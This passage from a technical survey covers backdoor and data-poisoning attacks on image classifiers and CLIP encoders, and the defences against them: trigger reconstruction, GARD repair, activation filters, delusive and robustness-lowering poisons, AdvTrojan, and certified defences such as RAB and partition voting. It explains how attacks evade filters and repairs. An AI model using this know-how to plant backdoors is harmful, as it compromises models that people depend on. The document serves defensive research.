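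Most of these tests also used small convolutional networks with ten classes, where the underlying observation is strongest. On CIFAR-100, the transformers backdoored with overlays and computed patches hardly ever classified adversarial images as the target class. Fine-tuning on such images might still weaken the backdoor, but Niu and colleagues' explanation for why it works would no longer apply. Karayalçin and colleagues note that existing backdoor defences are much less effective on vision transformers.

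### Reconstructing the trigger first

Neural Cleanse, an older repair method, searches the trained network for patterns that could serve as triggers, adds them to images from all classes, and fine-tunes the network on these images so that it learns to ignore the patterns. It works poorly on complex triggers because the search often returns a pattern quite different from the real trigger.

Adversarial training before the repair appears to make the search easier. Weng and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to ordinary networks with dirty-label backdoors and to adversarially trained networks with clean-label backdoors. Each cell gives attack success before the repair, followed by the rate after it:

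| Images and trigger | Ordinary training, false labels | Adversarial training, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sticker | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, complex watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet, complex watermark | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

The repair worked against stickers in both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks. Against watermarks, it left the attack with about two fifths of its original success rate in the ordinary networks, but only about 1% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet in the adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, the pattern the search recovered from the robust network looked somewhat like the real watermark. This makes sense if robust networks respond to visible features, because a search that follows their gradients would then produce visible shapes instead of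 noise.

The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training, because the labels also differ. A backdoor trained with false labels has to outweigh the evidence from the object in the picture, while one trained with correct labels only adds to that evidence and may be easier to erase however the network was trained. Weng and colleagues could have separated the two causes by testing clean-label watermarks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, where they had worked well even without adversarial training.

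Even on a robust network, Neural Cleanse works only if it can reconstruct the trigger as a single pattern. In tests by Niu and colleagues, it failed completely against warps and against triggers that differ between images. It also had no effect on an attack that used a simple patch to shift each image's predicted class to the next one in the list, instead of to a single target. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced that attack's success rate from 94.4% to 0.6%, because fine-tuning does not depend on finding a target class.

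Searching for triggers may be more useful for detecting a backdoor than for removing it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful detection approach in their programme's competitions, especially as the networks grew larger. They add that it assumes a small, consistent trigger, requires a lot of computation, and works poorly when several triggers share a target.

### Repairing CLIP-type classifiers

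An attacker can backdoor a CLIP-type model by poisoning a small number of its training image–caption pairs, so that adding a trigger to any image moves its embedding closer to that of a chosen phrase. Repair is especially attractive for these models because the defender cannot easily repeat the original training.

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) first tested how well adversarial searches expose such backdoors. They used two attacks with the same target, "mushroom". BadVision spreads a faint, optimised pattern over the whole image, while BadCLIP puts an optimised 16×16 patch in the bottom-right corner. On 256 clean images, they searched for either a faint whole-image change or a 32×32 patch in the centre. They optimised each change only to move the model's representation of the image as far as possible from the original, without using the trigger or the target.

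For BadVision, the whole-image search raised the probability of "mushroom" by 30.61 percentage points and the patch search by 0.03. For BadCLIP, the whole-image search raised it by 0.11 points and the patch search by 3.43. "Mushroom" rose more than any other of the 1,000 ImageNet classes when the search matched the type of trigger, but ranked 218th and 147th when it did not. The patch search worked even though its patch was larger than the real one and in a different place.

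These results help explain the uneven findings in vision transformers. PGD at 8/255 can make only faint changes, so it is poorly suited to finding patches. A defender who does not know the trigger should search for both faint changes and patches.

GARD does this in each training step. It finds the whole-image change δ, limited to 8/255, and the patch p that do the most damage, where damage means

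1 − sim( f(altered image), f(original image) )

Here f is the image encoder and sim is cosine similarity. The program then updates the encoder to bring both altered images back towards the original's representation, and also trains it on clean image–text pairs to preserve normal performance. The full loss is

L = λ₁·L_text + λ₂·L_whole + λ₃·L_patch

where the weights λ balance the three aims. The repaired model needs no extra computation when it is in use.

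Wang and colleagues compared GARD with four other repairs. Ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR (short for "perturb and recover") all train the model further on clean data, and InverTune uses an adversarial patch to guess the target class and then reconstructs a trigger. Attack success on a CLIP transformer was:

| Defence | Clean images | Simple patch | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
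| None | none | 99.92% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500,000 | 44.09% | 89.61% | 38.14% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20,000 | 99.73% | 99.91% | 82.89% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 | 31.46% | 77.48% | 18.35% |
| CleanCLIP | 20,000 | 99.79% | 99.92% | 80.79% |
| PAR | 500,000 | 41.16% | 19.59% | 11.81% |
| PAR | 20,000 | 97.95% | 99.86% | 77.71% |
| InverTune | 50,000 | 6.10% | 4.70% | 55.70% |
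| GARD | 20,000 | 0.10% | 0.82% | 0.63% |

GARD also kept attack success below 1% against three other attacks and on a second, convolutional CLIP encoder. On that encoder, PAR also kept attack success to 2.5% or less for every attack, but its average clean accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 54.0% for GARD and 57.3% without a repair.

Ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR were at a disadvantage in the runs with 20,000 images. Those images came from ImageNet, whereas the 500,000 were captioned web images, so both the amount and the kind of data changed. The difference in data also makes GARD's clean accuracy look better by comparison. On the transformer, GARD averaged 59.9% over the six attacks, compared with 55.0% for CleanCLIP and 53.0% for PAR with their larger sets. But the accuracy test also used ImageNet, and fine-tuning on ImageNet images without any adversarial search raised accuracy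 about two points above that of the unrepaired model.

The evidence that GARD needs both searches is stronger, because Wang and colleagues removed one search at a time and changed nothing else. Without the patch search, BadCLIP still worked 99.84% of the time, and without the whole-image search, BadVision worked 36.63% of the time. GARD also works better when the practice patch is larger than the trigger. Attack success was 6.64% when the patch was the same size as the trigger and 0.53% when it was 1.5 times as wide.

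GARD depends heavily on the amount of clean data. BadVision still succeeded 87.59% of the time when GARD had 1,000 clean images, one per class, and 15.91% of the time when it had 10,000. The rate fell below 1% only with 20,000. That is a small set for everyday photographs, but Reese and colleagues point out that clean data can be expensive and hard to obtain in fields such as medical imaging.

A repair that looks for only one kind of trigger can fail against another, as InverTune did against BadVision. Wang and colleagues tested a BadCLIP model whose target was "banana", and InverTune's patch search correctly identified "banana" in 76% of cases. When they replaced the patch trigger with a whole-image one and kept the same target, the search identified "screen" in 73% of cases, so the repair worked on the wrong class.

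Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how GARD works. One strategy was to run two GARD updates on a copy of the model every five training steps and train the backdoor to survive them. The other tried to make the backdoored model less sensitive to GARD's searches, so that the repair would have less to correct. Applying each strategy to BadCLIP and BadVision gave four attacks, which succeeded at least 97% of the time before the repair and at most 0.76% of the time after it.

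This is better evidence than a test on existing attacks alone, but the adaptive attacks may have been weak. In three of the four cases, attack success after the repair was lower than for the original attack, so the adaptation does not seem to have made the backdoor harder to remove. The adaptive attacks also simulated only two updates of a repair that makes ten passes through 20,000 images. An attacker with more computation could simulate many more updates.

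### Whether the backdoor is really gone

All these success rates come from tests with the attacker's original trigger. A repair can stop that exact pattern from working while leaving much of the backdoor in place. Karayalçin and colleagues cite a 2024 study on the "superficial safety" of backdoor defences, in which Min and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed against repaired networks can reactivate the backdoor. An attacker with access to the repaired network could therefore search for a new version of the trigger.

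Ordinary networks also have adversarial examples, so finding one in a repaired network does not prove that the backdoor has survived. A fairer test would compare the repaired network with one that never had the backdoor. If small changes send images to the backdoor's target class more easily in the repaired network than in the other, some of the backdoor remains.

Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a backdoor can partly survive repair even when attack success is close to zero. They compared the model's representations of clean and triggered images. After GARD, the similarity was 0.993 for BadCLIP, so its patch had almost no influence left. For BadVision, the similarity rose from 0.548 before the repair to 0.817. BadVision's faint trigger still moved the representation considerably, but not enough to change many predictions. Some of that movement may be unrelated to the backdoor,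 since an optimised perturbation can also disturb a clean model.

Reese and colleagues describe a US research programme that tested many repairs and concluded that mitigation can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a model is completely clean because weaknesses may remain. They add that most repairs rely on rules of thumb that change from task to task, and that adaptive attacks easily break such repairs.

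The programme scored repairs by a measure called fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the clean accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after)/A_before × C_after/C_before

A competition on street-sign classifiers scored defenses using attack success rate and clean accuracy. Simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The best method in the comparison scored 0.94 or 0.97, depending on which of two figures in the report is correct, and triggers still worked 7% of the time. It compares the network's activations on each new image with those on 300 reference images and corrects them if they look suspicious. This counteracts the backdoor during use but leaves it in the network. The method also had to learn what to correct from a collection of 288 networks, half of them backdoored, which few defenders have.

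By the same formula, the adversarial fine-tuning of Niu and colleagues would score about 0.98 on CIFAR-10. This score can't be used to rank it against the programme's methods, because the programme tested those on different networks, including clean ones. But even a score this high is consistent with the programme's caution, since fidelity covers only the original trigger and others might still work.

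Reese and colleagues also describe repairs that use no adversarial images. One, SEAM, retrains the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with a small set of correct labels. They report that SEAM did better than earlier repairs on images and text. They still recommend combining methods, such as using a fast filter to reject suspicious inputs while the defender separately examines and repairs the model.

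## Can an attacker exploit robust training?

An attacker who expects a defender to use adversarial training can choose an attack that exploits it. Some of these attacks make poisoned images harder to filter out, and others make the trained network less accurate or less robust. An attacker with more control over training can also plant a weakness that appears only when an image has both a trigger and a small adversarial change.

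### Filtering out poisoned images

Weng and colleagues tested two well-known filters that remove suspicious images before final training. Both examine a network's activations, the values its neurons compute for each image. If some neurons respond to the trigger and others to the object, poisoned and clean images in the target class should produce different activations.

The first filter, spectral signatures, has four steps:

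1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. Record one hidden layer's activations for every image with the target label.
3. Reduce each set of activations to a short signature, using a statistical method that separates mixed signals.
4. Remove the images whose signatures lie farthest from the average, and train the final network on the rest.

The second filter, activation clustering, splits the images into two groups by their activations and removes the more suspicious group. Weng and colleagues made both tests easier for the defender by giving the first filter the target class and, for the second, removing whichever group actually contained more poisoned images.

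The table gives the share of removed images that were poisoned, at three poisoning rates:

| Images and filter | Labels and training | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, spectral signatures | False labels, ordinary | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10, spectral signatures | Correct labels, adversarial | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, activation clustering | False labels, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 5.58% |
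| CIFAR-10, activation clustering | Correct labels, adversarial | 48.2% | 9.59% | 5.01% |
| ImageNet, spectral signatures | False labels, ordinary | 100% | 84.6% | 100% |
| ImageNet, spectral signatures | Correct labels, adversarial | 50.5% | 13.1% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, activation clustering | False labels, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, activation clustering | Correct labels, adversarial | 47.8% | 9.67% | 3.72% |

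With the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the filters did no better than chance. At the 5% poisoning rate, half of the target class is poisoned, so a random selection from it would also be about half poisoned. At the two lower rates, a random selection would be about 10% and 5% poisoned, almost exactly what the filters achieved.

Random removal leaves the poisoned share of the class unchanged. When Weng and colleagues retrained on the data that remained after activation clustering, the backdoor was barely weaker. Performance on clean images dropped considerably because the filter had removed many unpoisoned images from one class.

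Weng and colleagues conclude that the filters work but do not apply to adversarially robust networks. Their test supports a narrower claim because it changes both the labels and the training, and either could explain why the filters fail. A truck labelled "bird" has activations unlike those of real birds, so a filter may find it without detecting the trigger. A correctly labelled bird with a small patch may be harder to find because it still looks mostly like the other birds. Testing the filters on patched images with correct labels in an ordinary network would separate the two causes.

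The filters also failed without adversarial training when poisoned images were rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, at most 5.58% of the images they removed from the ordinary network's data were poisoned, again close to chance. Adversarial training may therefore help the attacker mainly indirectly, by making weak clean-label patches effective enough to use.

### Poisoning that lowers ordinary accuracy

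Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. In a delusive attack, the attacker slightly alters the training images but leaves their labels correct, so that the trained network performs badly on ordinary images. Data owners can use the same technique to protect their own images, which still look normal to people but become almost useless for training.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) explains why this can work. Suppose a small change makes a network classify a cat as a dog. The change adds features that the network associates with dogs, but the label is still "cat". Training on many such images therefore has much the same effect as training on false labels. Networks trained on these images could not classify even the original versions of them. Adding random noise to the images instead did not have this effect.

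The theorem that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 gave researchers a reason to expect adversarial training to stop these attacks, as long as the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. They also tested six attacks on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy was:

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD training |
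|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Computed by a specially trained network | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Each image moved towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Each image moved towards its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, towards its own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
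| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

PGD training either kept accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level or raised it slightly. Training with random noise barely helped in most cases. The random patterns, which took about six seconds to generate, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to chance.

In practice, the defender can sometimes use a smaller budget than the attacker. When Tao and colleagues limited the attacks to an L2 budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for two attacks, 0.25 for two others and 0.1 for the random patterns.

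But the changes made to images during training have to cover the misleading feature. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks relied only on the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 of the full scale, but accuracy on test images with random digits was still only about 50%, no better than guessing.

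Tao and colleagues instead let the digit change completely during training and kept the photograph fixed, which raised accuracy on those test images to between 88.6% and 91.2%. They knew which half of the picture was misleading, but a defender facing an unknown poison would not.

### Poisoning that lowers robust accuracy

The 2021 theorem covers only accuracy on ordinary images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, found that poisoned data can leave an adversarially trained network accurate on ordinary images but easy to fool with small changes to them. The attacker moves each training image towards its correct class, which strengthens faint features that a robust network should ignore.

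The earlier example with one bold feature and many faint ones shows how this works. Each faint feature has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class, and the attacker and the defender can both change any feature by 0.04:

- On clean data, the search during adversarial training moves the mean to −0.02, so the network learns to ignore the faint features.
- On poisoned data, the attacker has already raised the mean to 0.06. The search can lower it only to 0.02, so the faint features still point to the correct class and the network keeps using them.
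- At test time, the images are no longer strengthened. Their mean starts at 0.02, and an attack with the same budget moves it to −0.02.

For a similar problem, Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training on the poisoned data produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data. If the features vary little enough, 7,500 faint features with these means can push that classifier's accuracy under attack below 1%. Poisoning in the opposite direction does no harm in this problem. It moves the faint features to −0.02, but the search can move them back to 0.02, so they are unreliable and the network ignores them.

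A larger training budget can solve the problem. In the example, a budget of 0.06 cancels the strengthened features completely. More generally, if the attacker's budget is ε both in training and at test time, a training budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any such poison:

(average worst-case loss on the original data, with budget ε) ≤ (average worst-case loss on the poisoned data, with budget 2ε)

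An image altered at test time lies within ε of the original, and the original lies within ε of its poisoned version. The altered image is therefore within 2ε of an image used in training.

Tao and colleagues then tested the attack on real images, with a budget of 8/255 for the poison, the training and the test. They used a slightly robust network to find changes that made each training image easier to classify. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack:

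| Dataset | Trained on clean images | Trained on poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% / 46.99% | 88.07% / 35.44% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.95% / 50.50% | 96.06% / 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% / 24.30% | 62.22% / 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% / 18.54% | 55.92% / 12.53% |

Clean accuracy rose every time, so a defender who measured only that would think the data was unusually good. Four older poisons, designed to lower ordinary accuracy, reduced accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by at most 2.2 points. The new poison also worked without knowledge of the victim's network, lowering accuracy under 20-step PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other network designs.

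*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) also reports poisons that make adversarial training ineffective. They worked against TRADES even though the attacker had prepared them with a different training method.

Tao and colleagues compared several replies to their own attack on CIFAR-10:

| Training on poisoned images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
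| PGD, 8/255, with random noise | 87.62% | 36.25% |
| PGD, 8/255, with part of each image covered | 88.26% | 37.61% |
| PGD, 8/255, with smoothed images | 83.95% | 40.07% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63% | 47.83% |
| PGD, 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The larger budgets raised robust accuracy slightly above the 46.99% that PGD training on clean data achieved at 8/255. Clean accuracy was only about two points lower than with clean training data.

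A real defender would have a harder time choosing the budget than Tao and colleagues, who compared budgets using clean test images. A defender with only poisoned data would have to test on images whose faint features the attacker has also strengthened, which would make the network look more robust than it is. The defender could instead use the full 2ε, but this requires a good estimate of ε and lowers clean accuracy somewhat further.

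The attack also requires control of most of the dataset. Tao and colleagues usually assumed that the attacker alters every image. This is plausible when one organisation releases its own data, but much less so when the images come from many websites. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 37.61% when all the training images were poisoned, 49.20% when 40% were, and 50.63% when none were.

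Even a small share of clean images helped. A network trained on 10% clean and 90% poisoned images had 41.51% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for one trained on the clean images alone, so the poisoned images were still worth keeping. A backdoor, by contrast, can work with a few dozen altered images.

### Poisoning that makes classes overlap

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a poisoning attack that lowers the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. When the poison and the training both had a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31%, about seven times as much as earlier methods. Wen and colleagues compare this to discarding 83% of the training images. The comparison is plausible, since Tao and colleagues got 70.99% clean accuracy from PGD training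 on a random fifth of CIFAR-10, 11 points less than from training on the full set.

The method gives images from different classes similar features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One moves each image away from the centre of its own class in a network's feature space, and the other moves it towards the centre of the nearest other class. Both leave the network with less information for telling the classes apart.

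This result does not contradict the 2021 theorem. The theorem bounds the loss on the original images by the worst-case loss on the poisoned ones, but it does not show that training can make the worst-case loss small. If the poison makes two classes overlap, every classifier may have a high worst-case loss, and the theorem then guarantees very little.

A larger training budget may not counter the attack, because it lets the search move images from different classes even closer together, which makes the training problem harder. Wen and colleagues report that their attack also works against larger training budgets and adaptive defences, when only part of the training data is poisoned, and on unfamiliar network designs.

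The attack offers data owners only limited protection. A CIFAR-10 network that normally reaches 82% to 85% accuracy after adversarial training would still reach about 70%, so someone could build a usable classifier from the photographs. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes an attempt to make protective changes last longer by hiding other recognisable pictures inside the images. Ordinary data augmentation disrupts these pictures less easily than fine patterns. The survey also cites evidence that slightly changing a trained network's weights can restore accuracy lost to some protective methods.

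### Weaknesses that need both a trigger and a small change

Most tests for backdoors add a possible trigger and check whether the prediction changes, while most tests for robustness add a small adversarial change to an image without a trigger. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues) presents AdvTrojan, an attack that evades both kinds of test.

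A network with this backdoor behaves like an adversarially trained network on images without the trigger. On images with the trigger, it behaves like an ordinary network, which usually classifies them correctly but has almost no resistance to small adversarial changes. The attacker therefore has to add both the trigger and an adversarial change to cause an error. Liu and colleagues train the network to imitate an ordinary one whenever the trigger is present.

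On CIFAR-10, the network was 89.29% accurate on ordinary images and 39.82% accurate under PGD at 8/255, about the same as a normal adversarially trained network in the paper's tests. With both the trigger and an adversarial change, accuracy fell to 0.27%. It was 1.37% when the attacker computed the change on a separate ordinary network, so the attack does not require access to the deployed one. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder, with success rates from 52.19% to 87.01% depending on the chosen class.

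Neural Cleanse, which searches a network for possible triggers, flagged none of the CIFAR-10 classes as suspicious. STRIP, another detector, overlays an incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. It misses almost no ordinary backdoor triggers, but with a 2% false-alarm rate it missed 80% of the AdvTrojan images on MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10. A combination of the two methods missed every AdvTrojan image on all three datasets tested.

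Liu and colleagues also tried a defence based on certificates, which proved stability against changes with an L2 length of up to 0.4. Accuracy on the certified images was at most 0.39%. The certificates can still be correct, because the adversarial change could exceed the certified limit even without the trigger. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

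They then adapted Neural Cleanse to their attack, so that it searches for a pattern that leaves predictions correct but makes them vulnerable to small changes. It failed to flag any class, apparently because it has to search for the trigger and the adversarial change together. But this was one defence, designed by the attack's inventors, and a better search might succeed.

It is also unclear how well the attack would work through poisoned data alone. Liu and colleagues write that poisoning is enough, but their threat model lets the attacker slightly alter the network's parameters during training. They also label their poisoned images with an ordinary network's outputs, while most image datasets give only one class per image. If defenders ran their own adversarial training, it would alter the triggered images too. Where those images had correct labels, this could teach the network to resist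 the changes the attacker needs.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who supplies the network and can alter the image later. The attacker solves

min_θ E[ min_x L(θ, x, t) ]

where x stays close to the original image, θ stays close to the parameters of a clean network, and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. Unlike in adversarial training, both parts of the problem serve the attacker, who alternately adjusts the image to suit the network and the network to suit the image.

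A small change to the image greatly reduces how much the attacker has to change the network. On traffic signs, changing the image by one twentieth of what a test-time attack alone would need cut the effect on other images' predictions by more than 48%, compared with poisoning alone. Pang and colleagues explain that poisoning bends the boundary between classes until the chosen image falls on the wrong side. If the attacker first moves the image towards the boundary, the bend can be smaller and affects far fewer other images. However, poisoning alone lowered accuracy on other traffic signs by only 0.27%, so there was little damage to avoid.

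Pang and colleagues next retrained the poisoned networks adversarially. On skin lesion images, PGD then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with an image change about one thirtieth as large. The joint attack prepares the network for particular images instead of planting a trigger that works on many, so this result is consistent with the success of adversarial fine-tuning against triggers.

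Changes to the skin-lesion pictures were limited to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving a picture in that format could erase the change.

The attacker can also choose the balance between the two changes to avoid detection. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger image change raised one input detector's success rate from 17% to 53%, but lowered that of a detector that examines the network from 63% to 44%. At one setting on CIFAR-10, two input detectors caught 29% and 43% of the attacks, and the network detector caught 29%. If their errors were independent, a defender who used all three would catch about 71%, though with more false alarms.

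## What can be proved about resistance to backdoors?

Researchers can prove that poisoning a few training images did not change a prediction, but for colour photographs the proofs cover far fewer poisoned images than a working backdoor attack needs. Cryptographers have also proved that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the finished network will find.

### Why a certificate for test images does not rule out a backdoor

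A certificate against test-time changes applies to one trained network. The proof is based on the network's fixed parameters, not on the data that produced them. The certificate covers a planted trigger only if the trigger fits within the certified limits, and most patches exceed those limits.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges mentioned earlier for patches, shows how such a proof works. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. At the last layer, if one class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

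Weng and colleagues trained networks with and without IBP on data poisoned with their weak clean-label patches:

| Images and poisoning rate | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | Ordinary | 99.4% | none | 36.3% |
| MNIST, 5% | IBP | 97.5% | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | Ordinary | 87.9% | none | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | IBP | 47.7% | 24% | 100% |
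| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | Ordinary | 88.7% | none | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | IBP | 50.8% | 25.8% | 100% |

The MNIST network had valid certificates for 84.1% of the test digits, and the trigger still worked 92.4% of the time. Both are possible because the certificates covered changes of up to 0.4 of the full scale in each pixel, while a patch can change a pixel completely. A certificate can even hold for a triggered image. If the network classifies every image with the patch as a seven, and no small change alters that classification, IBP will certify it.

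The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence because the IBP networks misclassified about half of the ordinary images. IBP also does not scale to the ResNets that Weng and colleagues used elsewhere, so the test covers only smaller networks.

A certificate protects against a planted trigger that stays within the certificate's limits. The proof behind PatchCleanser, the masking defence, therefore covers a sticker that an attacker has trained the network to recognise, as long as the sticker is small enough.

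### Adding noise to the training set

To cover poisoning, a proof has to treat the training set as part of the input. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, did this by extending randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of a test image and takes the most common prediction. They add the noise to the training images instead:

1. Make N copies of the training set and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every image in every copy.
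2. Train one network on each copy.
3. Let the N networks vote on the test image.

If the noise is much larger than the trigger, a poisoned training set and a clean one look almost alike after the noise, and the vote can differ only slightly. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If the attacker has added the same pattern δ to r training images, the prediction cannot depend on the pattern as long as

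‖δ‖₂ < σ/(2√r) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 length of the pattern and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.256/√r. The guarantee then covers a trigger of length 0.1 if it appears in at most six training images.

A length of 0.1 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour pixel from black to white has a length of √3, or about 1.73. Weber and colleagues tested a one-pixel pattern, a four-pixel pattern and a blended overlay, each faint enough to have a length of 0.1. They fine-tuned 1,000 pretrained networks on 50 images, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

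Certified accuracy is the share of triggered images that the vote classified correctly with a large enough certificate, counting only images on which the attack had fooled an undefended network. It was 24.1% to 24.5% on CIFAR-10 and 9.2% to 15.9% on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The vote classified about 43% of these CIFAR-10 images correctly when no certificate was required.

The networks in the vote were trained only on noisy images, so they do poorly on clean test images. Weber and colleagues therefore give each network its own fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of its parameters, and add it to every test image. In a test against the blended overlay on ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy for the smallest triggers from around 20% to around 80%.

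The guarantee has a precise meaning. Write g(x, D) for the prediction on image x after training on data D, and let x' be the test image with its trigger. Then RAB guarantees

g(x', poisoned data) = g(x', same data without the pattern)

The guarantee compares votes on the same triggered image, with and without the pattern in the training set. It does not compare the triggered image with the original. The attacker gains nothing from putting the pattern in the training set, but the vote can still be wrong. The labels are also the same in both training sets. If the attacker has labelled cats as "bird", those false labels remain in the data without the pattern, and the proof does not cover the harm they do.

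The limit applies to the combined length of the changes across the whole training set, which is why √r appears in the formula. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly found that the basic approach was possible in theory but had limited effectiveness with the noise methods then available.

### Voting among networks trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assume that the attacker can poison only a limited number of training images, but can change those images completely and give them any label. The defender divides the training set into k parts, trains one network on each part, and takes the class with the most votes.

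A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image itself, so inserting or deleting an image changes only one part. For photographs, Levine and Feizi sum the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. The training must also be repeatable, so the program sorts the images in each part and fixes the random seed.

The bound follows by counting votes. Suppose class A has n_A votes and the runner-up B has n_B. Each insertion or deletion can change at most one network's vote, and the worst change takes a vote from A and gives it to B. After ρ changes, A has at least n_A − ρ votes and B has at most n_B + ρ. A still wins if

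n_A − ρ > n_B + ρ, or ρ < (n_A − n_B)/2

In a tie, the class with the lower number wins. If that is A, then ρ may equal (n_A − n_B)/2.

If 70 of 100 networks vote for class A and 20 for the runner-up, the bound is (70 − 20)/2 = 25. After 25 changes the vote could be 45 to 45, so the certificate covers 25 changes if A wins ties and 24 if it does not. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another, so either certificate covers 12 altered images.

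One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, about 40 times as many. Altering 500 images counts as 1,000 changes. Because k networks can certify against at most k/2 changes, the defender would need at least 2,000 networks in complete agreement, each trained on about 25 images. Networks trained on so few images are rarely right, and even less often unanimous.

Levine and Feizi's measurements show how quickly this becomes a problem. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified:

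| Data | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

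On handwritten digits, the certificate covers 254 altered images, about 0.4% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it covers four images, and accuracy on clean images is only about 70%. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 poisoned images for a backdoor on CIFAR-10, and the poisoning rate reported for *Narcissus* would correspond to 25 images.

An attack with 75 images might still fail against the vote, because the certificate only shows how many poisoned images are too few to succeed. The proof assumes that a single poisoned image is enough to control a network's answer, which is probably too pessimistic for a network trained on about 1,000 images.

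Later methods improve on this one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each part to train several networks. Bagging trains each network on a random sample of the data and gives certificates that hold with high probability.

There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learning method needs n clean images to predict accurately, a training set of N images can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit, since N images are enough to train N/n networks on n images each. If a CIFAR-10 network needs about 1,000 images to be useful, the limit is in the tens of poisoned images. The conjecture is unproven. If it holds, the one remaining way to improve is to use a method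 that learns from fewer examples.

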